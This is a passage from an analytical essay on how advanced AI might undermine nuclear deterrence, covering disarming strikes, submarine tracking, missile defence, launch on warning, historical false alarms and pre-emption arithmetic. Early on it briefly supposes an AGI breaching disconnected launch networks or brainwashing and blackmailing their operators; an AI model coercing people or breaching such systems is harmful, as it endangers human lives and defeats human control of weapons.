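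Weisiger (2025) goes further in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* and says that AGI would have no reliable way around a disconnected network. That seems too confident given that Stuxnet reached one, even though Weisiger rules out only a reliable way. Fearon is more careful and admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, although he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser worries.

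### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker can practise parts of a disarming strike, such as hunting its own submarines, following the enemy's in peacetime, and testing its missiles on a range, but it cannot practise the whole strike. Testing malware on a rival's real launch network would look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to test it on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

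Fearon thinks this would make the odds impossible to calculate. An air traffic system also has thousands of parts that can fail, but it runs every day, and its operators learn from what goes wrong. A disarming strike would happen once. AGI could build a better simulation of it, but nobody could check whether the simulation was right, and the enemy would be trying to make it wrong.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon reports it, Geist argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no possible computer could finish it. The defender could make the problem harder with decoys and use AI to design the deception. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because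 computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. But an approximate answer that misses two launchers in a hundred would not be enough for a disarming strike.

### The arithmetic of destroying everything

The earlier calculation for a fleet of ten submarines applies to any number of targets. If an attacker has a chance p of destroying each of N targets, its chance of destroying them all is p^N, again assuming independence.

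| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target has a fair chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, and almost none if there are a hundred. The defender can add launchers to increase the number of targets, and use netting and decoys to make each one harder to destroy. When there are many targets, these measures don't have to work very well. If they reduce the attacker's chance against each of a hundred targets from 99.9 to 99 per cent, its chance of destroying them all falls from 90 to 37 per cent.

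Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, which the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping. Each launcher then has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a warhead through, and the chance that none does is about 61 per cent (0.995^100). Without the defence, that chance would be 0.6 per cent.

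Both sums assume independence, and a single shared weakness could change the results greatly. Suppose the attacker has a new sensor with a 90 per cent chance of working. If it works, the attacker finds and destroys all 100 launchers. If it fails, each launcher has an even chance of surviving. The attacker's chance of destroying any one launcher is still 95 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), but its chance of destroying all of them is now about 90 per cent. A breach of NC3 could have a similar effect, because blocking one order would prevent every crew waiting for it from launching.

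A shared weakness also makes failure much worse for the attacker. In the independent case, an average of five launchers survive, whereas with the new sensor either none survive or about fifty do. The attacker would be relying entirely on the 90 per cent figure, which it could not test. The defender can avoid depending on one secret by keeping different kinds of weapons and communication systems, since a sensor that exposes submarines would not find trucks. Britain, which has only submarines, lacks this protection. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls even the American submarine force "brittle", because losing one boat, or contact with it, removes all its missiles at once.

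### Can a rival adapt in time?

Countermeasures only help if they are in place before an attack. Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI progress produces military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states will be vulnerable for a time, even if they would be safe again a few years later.

The Soviet Union went through something like this with its submarines. Its early missile submarines, of the Hotel and Yankee classes, had to come fairly close to the American coast to fire, and on their way to the Atlantic they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States had laid microphones on the seabed to listen for them. Sound in the ocean bends back towards the depth where it travels most slowly, so a submarine's noise can carry for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave only a rough position, so an American attack submarine would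 find the Soviet boat and follow it, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, the microphones and patrol aircraft could often help it find the boat again.

Long and Green report that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following. The American advantage in tracking shrank later in the decade, when the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class. These submarines were still fairly loud, but their missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, which were too shallow for the long-range microphones to work well. The longer-range missiles therefore protected the submarines much as quieter engines might have. The Americans responded with ships that towed very long microphone arrays and with sensors that they could lay quickly around these waters, so they never entirely lost their advantage.

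This history partly supports both sides. The Soviet Union adapted, and according to Winter-Levy the United States never came close to being able to disarm it. But adapting took years, and the Americans had been doing much better than most outside experts believed. Outsiders had also underestimated American intelligence in the 1950s, when many analysts at RAND assumed that the United States could not locate Soviet bomber bases. American intelligence was debriefing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and some of them knew where military sites were. Experts who say today that nobody can find submarines or missile trucks are also working mostly from public evidence.

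AGI could make such a window harder for the victim to notice. Rivals would see a country laying millions of sensors in the sea, but Winter-Levy pointed out that they might not learn of a breakthrough if the country secretly used better AI to analyse data it already collects. In that case, they could not respond as they did to earlier advances. They could still take precautions, such as hanging nets or sending more submarines to sea, but they would have to pay for them without knowing whether they were necessary.

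The attacker would also face delays. Even if AGI designed a perfect plan overnight, the armed forces would still have to build the equipment, train people to use it and persuade their leaders that it worked. Fearon expects the organisational work to be slow because it involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Winter-Levy agreed that organisational obstacles would probably outlast the technical ones, but thought it impossible to know for how long. Both he and Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion.

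### Would a leader settle for less?

The second major disagreement is about whether an attacker must destroy the entire arsenal, as the argument so far has assumed. Most academic theorists of deterrence think so, because even a tenth of a large arsenal would be devastating. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes Schelling making much the same point.

The opposing school favours damage limitation, which has long been American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also argue that a country able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Vaddi said, with some irony, that the aim is to end a nuclear war as a "mostly destroyed society" rather than a "completely destroyed" one.

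In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack Soviet mobile missiles. According to a declassified official history quoted by Long and Green, the requirement was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. That would fall short of a disarming strike, but the government thought it worth a great deal of money. AI could clearly help with a goal like this long before it made a disarming strike possible.

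A government may acquire the means to limit damage without wanting to start a war. Fearon thinks a planned attack outside a crisis would remain unlikely, because few political aims would justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In peacetime, a leader can avoid any losses by not attacking, but in a crisis, a leader who holds back may be attacked anyway.

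Suppose a leader expects to lose fifty cities if the enemy strikes first and twenty if his own side does. Attacking reduces his expected losses only if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40 per cent (20 ÷ 50). Now suppose AI improves his forces so that he would lose only five cities by going first. The threshold falls to 10 per cent. This calculation is crude, since it counts only his own cities and assumes he trusts numbers nobody can test. But it shows how AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if both sides could still retaliate.

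The weaker side can make the same calculation and may conclude that its enemy is more likely to attack, which gives it a reason to fire first. It may also be more pessimistic about its own forces than Fearon or Winter-Levy would be. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Chinese strategists already believed that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike.

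## Building more weapons and new ways to deliver them

A government that fears for its deterrent can buy more weapons, or weapons that are harder to intercept, without changing its launch procedures. This looks like the safest response, because another silo or submarine doesn't by itself make anyone quicker to fire. China is already enlarging its arsenal, Russia is developing new kinds of delivery system, and France has announced that it will build more warheads.

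Extra silos protect a country by using up its attacker's warheads. At two warheads per silo, an attack on China's roughly 320 new silos would take about 640 warheads, whether or not the silos hold missiles. That is more than a third of the warheads the United States deploys. A country can also build silos without good AI, since they are mostly concrete and labour.

Pimpale agrees that expansion would work in the short term, because the attacker would have to build up its own forces before it could be sure of success. In the longer term, he expects the cost-exchange ratio to turn against the country that is behind in AI. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise predicts that nuclear arsenals would only give a state without comparable AI more time. How much time probably depends on what the state builds. More silos force the attacker to build additional accurate warheads,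 but more missile trucks add little if one satellite network can track them all.

### Why the rival feels threatened

Adding warheads to strengthen a deterrent can make both sides less safe, because a warhead bought for retaliation will usually also work in a first strike. Suppose that two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece, and that it takes two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. Neither can disarm the other, because that would take 200 warheads. If both then put four warheads on every missile, so that any survivors could do more damage, each has 400 warheads, and whichever fires first can destroy the other's silos with half of its missiles and keep the rest.

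Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less secure, and the rival responds. Submarines worsen the dilemma less than silos do because they are less tempting targets. But Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an arms race would be expensive and would increase mutual distrust even if every deterrent survived it. He also expected more accidents, for instance if crews drove missile trucks faster to avoid detection.

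### China's silos and the end of New START

Outside researchers discovered China's three new silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) projects that the Chinese arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The Chinese government says it keeps only the minimum force its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first, but it has said little about why that minimum has risen. It may fear an American disarming strike, as some Chinese strategists did years ago, or it may want more freedom to fight a conventional war over Taiwan. Satellite photographs cannot show which motive explains the buildup, because both would lead China to build the same silos.

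China's build-up has already affected relations between the United States and Russia. The New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, President Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the American government did not want to restrict its arsenal while China's was growing.

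Russian officials see the American decision as more threatening. Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told a state news agency that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning its ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. The United States has roughly 1,900 warheads in storage. With the limits gone, it could in principle deploy as many warheads as it used to disarm Russia in Lieber and Press's model, although some of the stored weapons are bombs and loading the rest would take time. Even if American planners wanted the extra warheads only because they now have two large rivals to deter, Russian planners would still have to take them into account.

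Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and Schwartz and Horowitz hold it mostly responsible for the treaty's expiry. Just after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant later found that, for the first time since the 1970s, there was no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation on limits. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that in 2026 President Macron announced a larger French arsenal and said that France would stop publishing its size.

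### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the missile shield now called Golden Dome, meant to stop attacks from great powers as well as smaller states. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that a first stage would be complete by 2028. This stage is more modest and would connect existing systems to defend against a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and other new technology.

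Interceptors in orbit are the most expensive part of the original idea. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, whereas Guetlein puts his programme at $185 billion over ten. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that $743 billion of the CBO estimate would go on these interceptors. Engaging ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors in orbit, because so few are within reach of a rising missile at any moment. They fall out of orbit after about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades.

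That comes to about $74 billion for each missile in the salvo. Assuming the shield's cost grows in proportion to the salvo, each additional missile would still cost the defence about $7 billion even if AI cut costs by a factor of ten, as Pimpale forecasts for military hardware. Building more missiles therefore remains a cheap way to counter this kind of shield, particularly if they are based close together, as China's are, and can all launch at once. It works much less well after a successful first strike. If only a few missiles survive and their crews fire them hours apart, each will face the whole defence.

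The CBO says that Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical missile defence system with the forces they already have, but might enlarge those forces anyway to be sure of keeping that ability. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) also argues that an adversary could easily get around orbital interceptors and would respond to them in destabilising ways. A cautious government might react this strongly even to a weak defence, because silos and submarines take years to build and it has to plan for the defences it could face in 2035.

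American officials describe Golden Dome as a response too. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said adversaries had "already put interceptors in space". When TWZ asked what he meant, a spokesperson cited anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground and the air, and a satellite with a grappling arm.

Russia and China may be preparing for a system that is never built, and any silos they build in the meantime will remain if it is cancelled. Guetlein said in August that twelve contractors had passed the first tests of the orbital interceptors, and that flight tests would follow in 2027. But according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump*, a Romanian account of Bloomberg's reporting, the Pentagon has since dropped several companies from parts of the competition for poor results. One was Firefly, whose accounts Pimpale used to estimate how much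 AI could save. Guetlein has said that he will abandon the orbital interceptors if they cost too much, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 doubt that the programme is worth the money.

### Russia's torpedo and cruise missile

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Putin presented them in 2018 as answers to American missile defence. Neither travels through space, where interceptors are designed to hit ballistic missiles. Russia announced tests of both in October 2025, and claimed that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still listed such weapons as under development.

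Russia's existing missiles could already overwhelm American defences, so the declared motive makes sense mainly as insurance against much better defences in future. The weapons may also help Russia frighten NATO or give it something to trade in negotiations.

Russia's Poseidon torpedo is a poor weapon for starting a war. At 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo launched from 6,000 kilometres away would take two and a half days to arrive, by which time the enemy could have fired everything it had. This should make it less alarming than an accurate missile. But it would be hard to contact under water, so a torpedo launched because of a false report might destroy a port days after both governments had discovered the mistake. Poseidon also would not protect Russia against an attacker that sank the submarines that carry it while they were in harbour.

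Burevestnik is also slow, but it flies low, where radars built to detect ballistic missiles may miss it. American leaders could fear that Russia would use it to kill them without warning. Its nuclear engine is another hazard. In 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed at least five specialists who, according to American officials, had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea.

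### Weapons hidden near the enemy

Winter-Levy suggested that a state could get around even a perfect missile defence by releasing undersea drones near enemy ports, or by smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance. Ukraine smuggled conventional drones into Russia before its 2025 attack on Russian airfields. A strike on the owner's territory will not destroy a device that is already in place. But the device needs an order to detonate, so it helps less against an attack on communications.

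A hidden bomb can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but an enemy that knows will start searching. If it finds one bomb, it will have to decide whether the bomb is insurance or the beginning of an attack, without knowing how many others there are. It may decide to strike before the rest go off. If a hidden bomb exploded in a harbour by accident, the explosion would look exactly like a deliberate attack.

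The closest historical case to hiding bombs inside a rival country is the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly because it had few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. American aircraft photographed the sites before all the missiles were ready, and the two countries came very close to nuclear war. Bombs hidden inside the United States would be a much greater provocation than those missiles, which were on an ally's soil and under Soviet guard.

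### Attacks on satellites

A state that relies on missile trucks could attack the satellites that look for them. Lalwani explained that this would open gaps in coverage during which the trucks could move. Longer gaps help much more, because the area in which a truck might be is sixteen times as large after an hour as after fifteen minutes. AI may make such attacks easier. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, counts satellites among the moving targets that AI helps armed forces track and destroy.

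Lalwani thought states were unlikely to disable an adversary's satellites in peacetime because it would be so provocative. In a crisis, doing so could be mistaken for preparation for a disarming strike, since an attacker would also want to blind its enemy first. If American satellites over China stopped working, American commanders could not easily tell whether China was hiding its missiles or preparing to fire them, especially if those satellites also warned of launches. A technical fault during a crisis could cause the same alarm.

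CNAS recommends making space systems more resilient, partly to reduce the incentive to attack them. If a network has hundreds of satellites, shooting down ten opens only brief gaps in its coverage, so a desperate government might look for a weapon that could disable hundreds at once.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

A nuclear explosion in space could disable satellites. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific, Starfish Prime, disabled several, some through radiation that lingered after the explosion. Schwartz and Horowitz list a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among the weapons Russia is developing. Russia denies that it plans to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids, but in April 2024 it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

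For a country facing 7,800 interceptors, one such weapon might be much cheaper than hundreds of new missiles. But it would damage satellites indiscriminately, including the user's own and those of uninvolved countries. If it disabled early-warning satellites, both sides would have less information for judging whether an attack was coming.

Warheads in orbit could also attack targets on the ground. They would survive the destruction of every silo at home, and might come down within minutes of leaving orbit, from directions that enemy radars do not watch. These qualities would make them look like first-strike weapons. Since satellites follow predictable paths, their owner would have reason to use them before the enemy shot them down. Other governments could not easily tell which satellites carried warheads, so they might suspect harmless ones. A failed satellite could also bring its warhead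 down almost anywhere beneath its path.

### A treaty on interceptors and sensors

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power that states devote to military research. An earlier treaty did cap interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 each, all at one site, so neither had to keep adding missiles just to get through the other's defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

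Pimpale himself raises the objection that the leading state has no reason to sign a treaty that helps only the trailing state. He thinks arms control has worked only where both sides faced similar burdens.

This seems too pessimistic, because the two sides can give up different things. The American government wants to limit China's warheads, and China would benefit from limits on American interceptors. The 1972 bargain was partly such a trade. The treaty came with an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, which the Soviet Union had been adding quickly. The American government also gave up a defence that the Senate had come within one vote of blocking in 1969. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors are similarly uncertain, which makes them easier to trade away, though Russia and China may offer less for something Congress might cancel anyway.

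The country leading in AI also has reason to care how its rival reacts, because an accident with a smuggled bomb would kill the leading country's own citizens, however good its AI was. A government may be more willing to sign an agreement while it is unsure who will be ahead, since a country with a dominant lead and interceptors in orbit would have much less reason to bargain.

Limits on sensors would be harder to check than limits on interceptors. Other countries can count the satellites in a large constellation, even if they cannot always tell what each one does. But commercial radar satellites can already follow moving trucks, so a cap on military satellites would still leave an attacker with plenty of images. Counting satellites also would not show whether a country had become better at analysing those images.

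When Trump, Xi and Putin met in November 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits on weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China still wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). Xi also proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. This would not limit weapons, but if a government's satellites suddenly failed, it could at least ask its rivals whether they had attacked the satellites.

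## Launching on warning or striking first

Silos and submarines take years to build, but a government can decide within days to fire its existing missiles sooner. It can launch on warning of an attack, or strike before the enemy has fired anything. Either way, the enemy's warheads would hit empty silos, but a mistake could start a nuclear war.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

The American procedure is the best documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for responding to an attack by Russian intercontinental missiles. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for American silo missiles.

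| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of a rising missile |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president and his advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends a response |
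| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–18 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | The crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

This timetable has almost no slack. The last American missile may leave its silo at minute 27, just as the first Russian warhead lands, so if the decision to launch takes even a minute longer, some missiles could be destroyed before they launch.

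Estimates differ on how much of the half hour the president would have for his decision. Blair allows up to seven minutes after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts expect him to have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review his options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the alternatives. He could not take back a launch order if the alarm later proved false.

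Other people have little chance to correct the president. The defence secretary and the country's most senior general would join the call if they could, but Blair says they sometimes fail to join in time and speak only if the president asks for their views. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

An attack from nearby would be much faster. A submarine-launched missile on a low path might land after ten minutes, when the president in Blair's timetable has only just heard his options. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that hypersonic gliders, which steer around sensors, could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Satellites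 would still detect the rocket that lifts a glider, but they could not show where the glider was going.

### Which countries have the option

The United States has had some ability to launch on warning since the early 1960s. In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that early detection would give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet missiles destroyed them. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, a new chain of radars then gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos (National Security Archive, 2019). The option entered the country's war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

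American officials call launching on warning "launch under attack" and say they do not depend on it. Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, accepts that this is the policy but shares Blair's worry about how commanders would perform under such stress. Blair described the procedure as "going to war by checklist" and thought Russian leaders faced similar deadlines. The president is free to wait but would be under strong pressure to decide quickly.

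Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response once the government has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. In a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn link Russia's interest in launching quickly to fears about its mobile missiles. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on these missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later worried that the United States could find the mobile missiles, and began developing a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, for silos. A Sarmat would probably not survive an attack in its silo, so its crew would have to fire it while the attack was under way. Russia has, however, worked on a system to protect the silos by making incoming warheads explode a little way off.

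China is now developing the same option. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, so a few minutes' warning would have made no difference. Defence24's *Launch on warning* reports that in 2019 the Pentagon thought China only aspired to launch on warning, but four years later it described China as putting an "early warning counterstrike" into practice. The article also cites a 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, which concludes that China has the three things it needs: sensors that can track incoming missiles, forces that can fire within minutes, and a chain of command that can decide in time.

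China's early-warning system is still fragile. It has perhaps three to five satellites, and losing one might blind the whole network. It also has at least seven large radars with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. An intercontinental warhead covers that distance in roughly ten minutes, so without the satellites Chinese leaders would have much less time than the American president. If China launched on a false warning, it would unintentionally break its no-first-use promise.

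The other six nuclear powers have no comparable satellite networks. Britain and France don't need them as long as their submarines stay hidden. India and Pakistan are so close together that a missile from one could hit the other within minutes.

### What launching on warning protects

If a country can launch on warning, an attack on its silos may achieve nothing. Russia would have to fire 800 warheads to destroy the 400 American missiles in silos, at two warheads per missile, and if the Americans launched in time, the warheads would hit empty silos. Better guidance would not help. Satellites that tracked every missile truck would not help either if the trucks could also fire before the warheads arrived. The attacker cannot be sure that its victim will launch, but even a modest chance that hundreds of missiles will survive is a strong reason not to attack.

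Launching on warning is especially attractive to a country that is behind in AI. It can use the missiles it already owns, and sensors are cheaper than a new fleet of submarines. A missile defence would also have to stop the country's whole arsenal at once.

The United States gains much less from launching on warning. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack eight to twelve hours after the launch. (NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, says submarine missiles need twelve minutes to launch, compared with two for those in silos.) A president who waited might lose the silos but could still destroy Russia. This is one reason some of the strategists in a Reuters special report (2017) wanted to scrap the silo-based missiles. But their argument depends on the submarines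 staying hidden. If AGI made it possible to find them, the United States would have the same reason to fire early as everyone else.

Launching on warning also depends on sensors and the chain of command, which a more advanced attacker would probably target first. The threatened country might respond by giving commanders advance authority to launch, but that creates other dangers. An attack that began with malware or smuggled drones would also produce no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect. Launching on warning therefore protects much better against today's missiles than against the stranger weapons people imagine AGI inventing.

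### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Missile crews went on alert and fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

On 3 June 1980, American warning screens falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more, and bomber crews started their engines. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had turned some of the zeros into twos. The same thing happened three days later. During either the 1979 alarm or the first one in June 1980 (accounts differ), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told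 him 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to ring the president when the aide called back to say other sensors showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, because he did not trust the new satellites and doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Geist and Lohn point out that a similar fault during a crisis might lead officials to retaliate against an attack that never happened.

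On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message never reached the radar crews. The crews watched the rocket fly away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took the warning.

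In the American cases, officers had enough time to check a second set of sensors, which contradicted the first. Petrov relied mostly on his own judgement. If he had expected an attack that night, he might well have judged differently.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million, in which case an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If they put it at one in a hundred, as they might in a severe crisis, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. Leaders who think a rival's AI has found their submarines will be more inclined to expect an attack, and therefore to believe a false alarm.

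AI could also make false alarms rarer. American warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. But when false alarms are rarer, people believe each alarm more readily. If the system in the example gave a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, an alarm in quiet times would have a 9 per cent chance of being real. This change is worthwhile if the system is as accurate as its operators think. Shanahan (2025), a retired general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people tend to trust machines too much, particularly when short of time and under great stress. He also expects adversaries to feed such systems false information. An enemy could try to find a pattern of missile launches that the AI would classify as harmless, which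 might make a surprise attack more tempting.

### What one false alarm a decade adds up to

The four episodes since 1979 average a little under one a decade, though governments may have kept others secret. If the world has one serious false alarm every ten years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over thirty years is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.99^3). If each alarm has a 5 per cent chance, the thirty-year chance is about 14 per cent.

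Nobody knows how likely a single alarm is to lead to a launch. None of the four did, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each had carried a 16 per cent chance of a launch, the world would still have had about an even chance of getting through all four (0.84^4).

The danger also grows with the number of countries that launch on warning. If China's new system made serious false alarms 50 per cent more common, the thirty-year risk would rise from 3 to about 4 per cent on the lower assumption, and from 14 to about 21 per cent on the higher one.

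Launching on warning would justify this risk only if it reduced the chance of a deliberate attack by at least as much. That seems unlikely for the United States while its submarines are safe, but more plausible for a country that thinks it could lose its whole arsenal in an afternoon. This is why many of the people who worry about false alarms also want to keep deterrents secure.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

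Launching on warning requires a warning that an attack is under way, but a pre-emptive attacker acts only on a belief about what the enemy will do next. Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

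Whether this fear leads to war depends on how much a first strike would achieve. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula, mainly to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to build AGI. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and V the value of what the attacker then gains. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage D. Mounting the attack costs I in either case. The attacker's expected gain is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan counts waiting as zero, since it leaves things as they are, so an attack pays only if the prize is larger than

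V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose that I is 1 and D is 1,000, in arbitrary units, so that retaliation does the attacker a thousand times as much harm as carrying out the attack itself. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must have a value above 1,002, slightly more than the harm from retaliation. The threshold falls to about 112 if the chance of success is 90 per cent, and to about 11 if it is 99 per cent.

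Waiting also risks a loss if the rival may attack. Suppose the rival will strike first with probability q, causing the same loss of 1,000. Suppose too that the leader wants nothing from the war, so V is zero. The expected loss is then 1,000q from waiting and (1 − π) × 1,000 + 1 from striking. Striking has the smaller expected loss if q is larger than 1 − π + 0.001.

| Chance that a first strike disarms the rival | Prize needed if the rival will not attack | Chance of a rival attack above which striking pays, with no prize |
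|---|---|---|
| 0% | No prize is large enough | Never |
| 50% | 1,002 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 112 | 10.1% |
| 99% | 11 | 1.1% |

The fear Schelling described can lead a country to strike first even if it wants nothing from the war. Imagine two countries that each have a 90 per cent chance of disarming the other by going first. One of them thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival will attack out of ambition. That is below the threshold of about 10 per cent, so it waits. Then it considers that the rival may be just as nervous, and thinks there is another 6 per cent chance of an attack out of fear. The total is now 11 per cent, so by this calculation it should strike. If each country had only an even chance of disarming the other, the same fears would be far too small to justify a first strike.

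Real leaders would not calculate like this, and they could not know π to the nearest ten per cent. They also have choices the formula leaves out, such as dispersing their weapons or calling the other side. But the formula shows why better first-strike weapons can be dangerous even if both governments want peace.

AI may also lead a state to believe that an attack is coming. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which disable an enemy's missiles before they take off, and in AI systems that predict when a launch is coming. A false prediction would be harder to expose than the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Those ended when officers looked for missiles in the air and found none, but the same check couldn't disprove a prediction that the enemy will fire in an hour.

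### "Use it or lose it"

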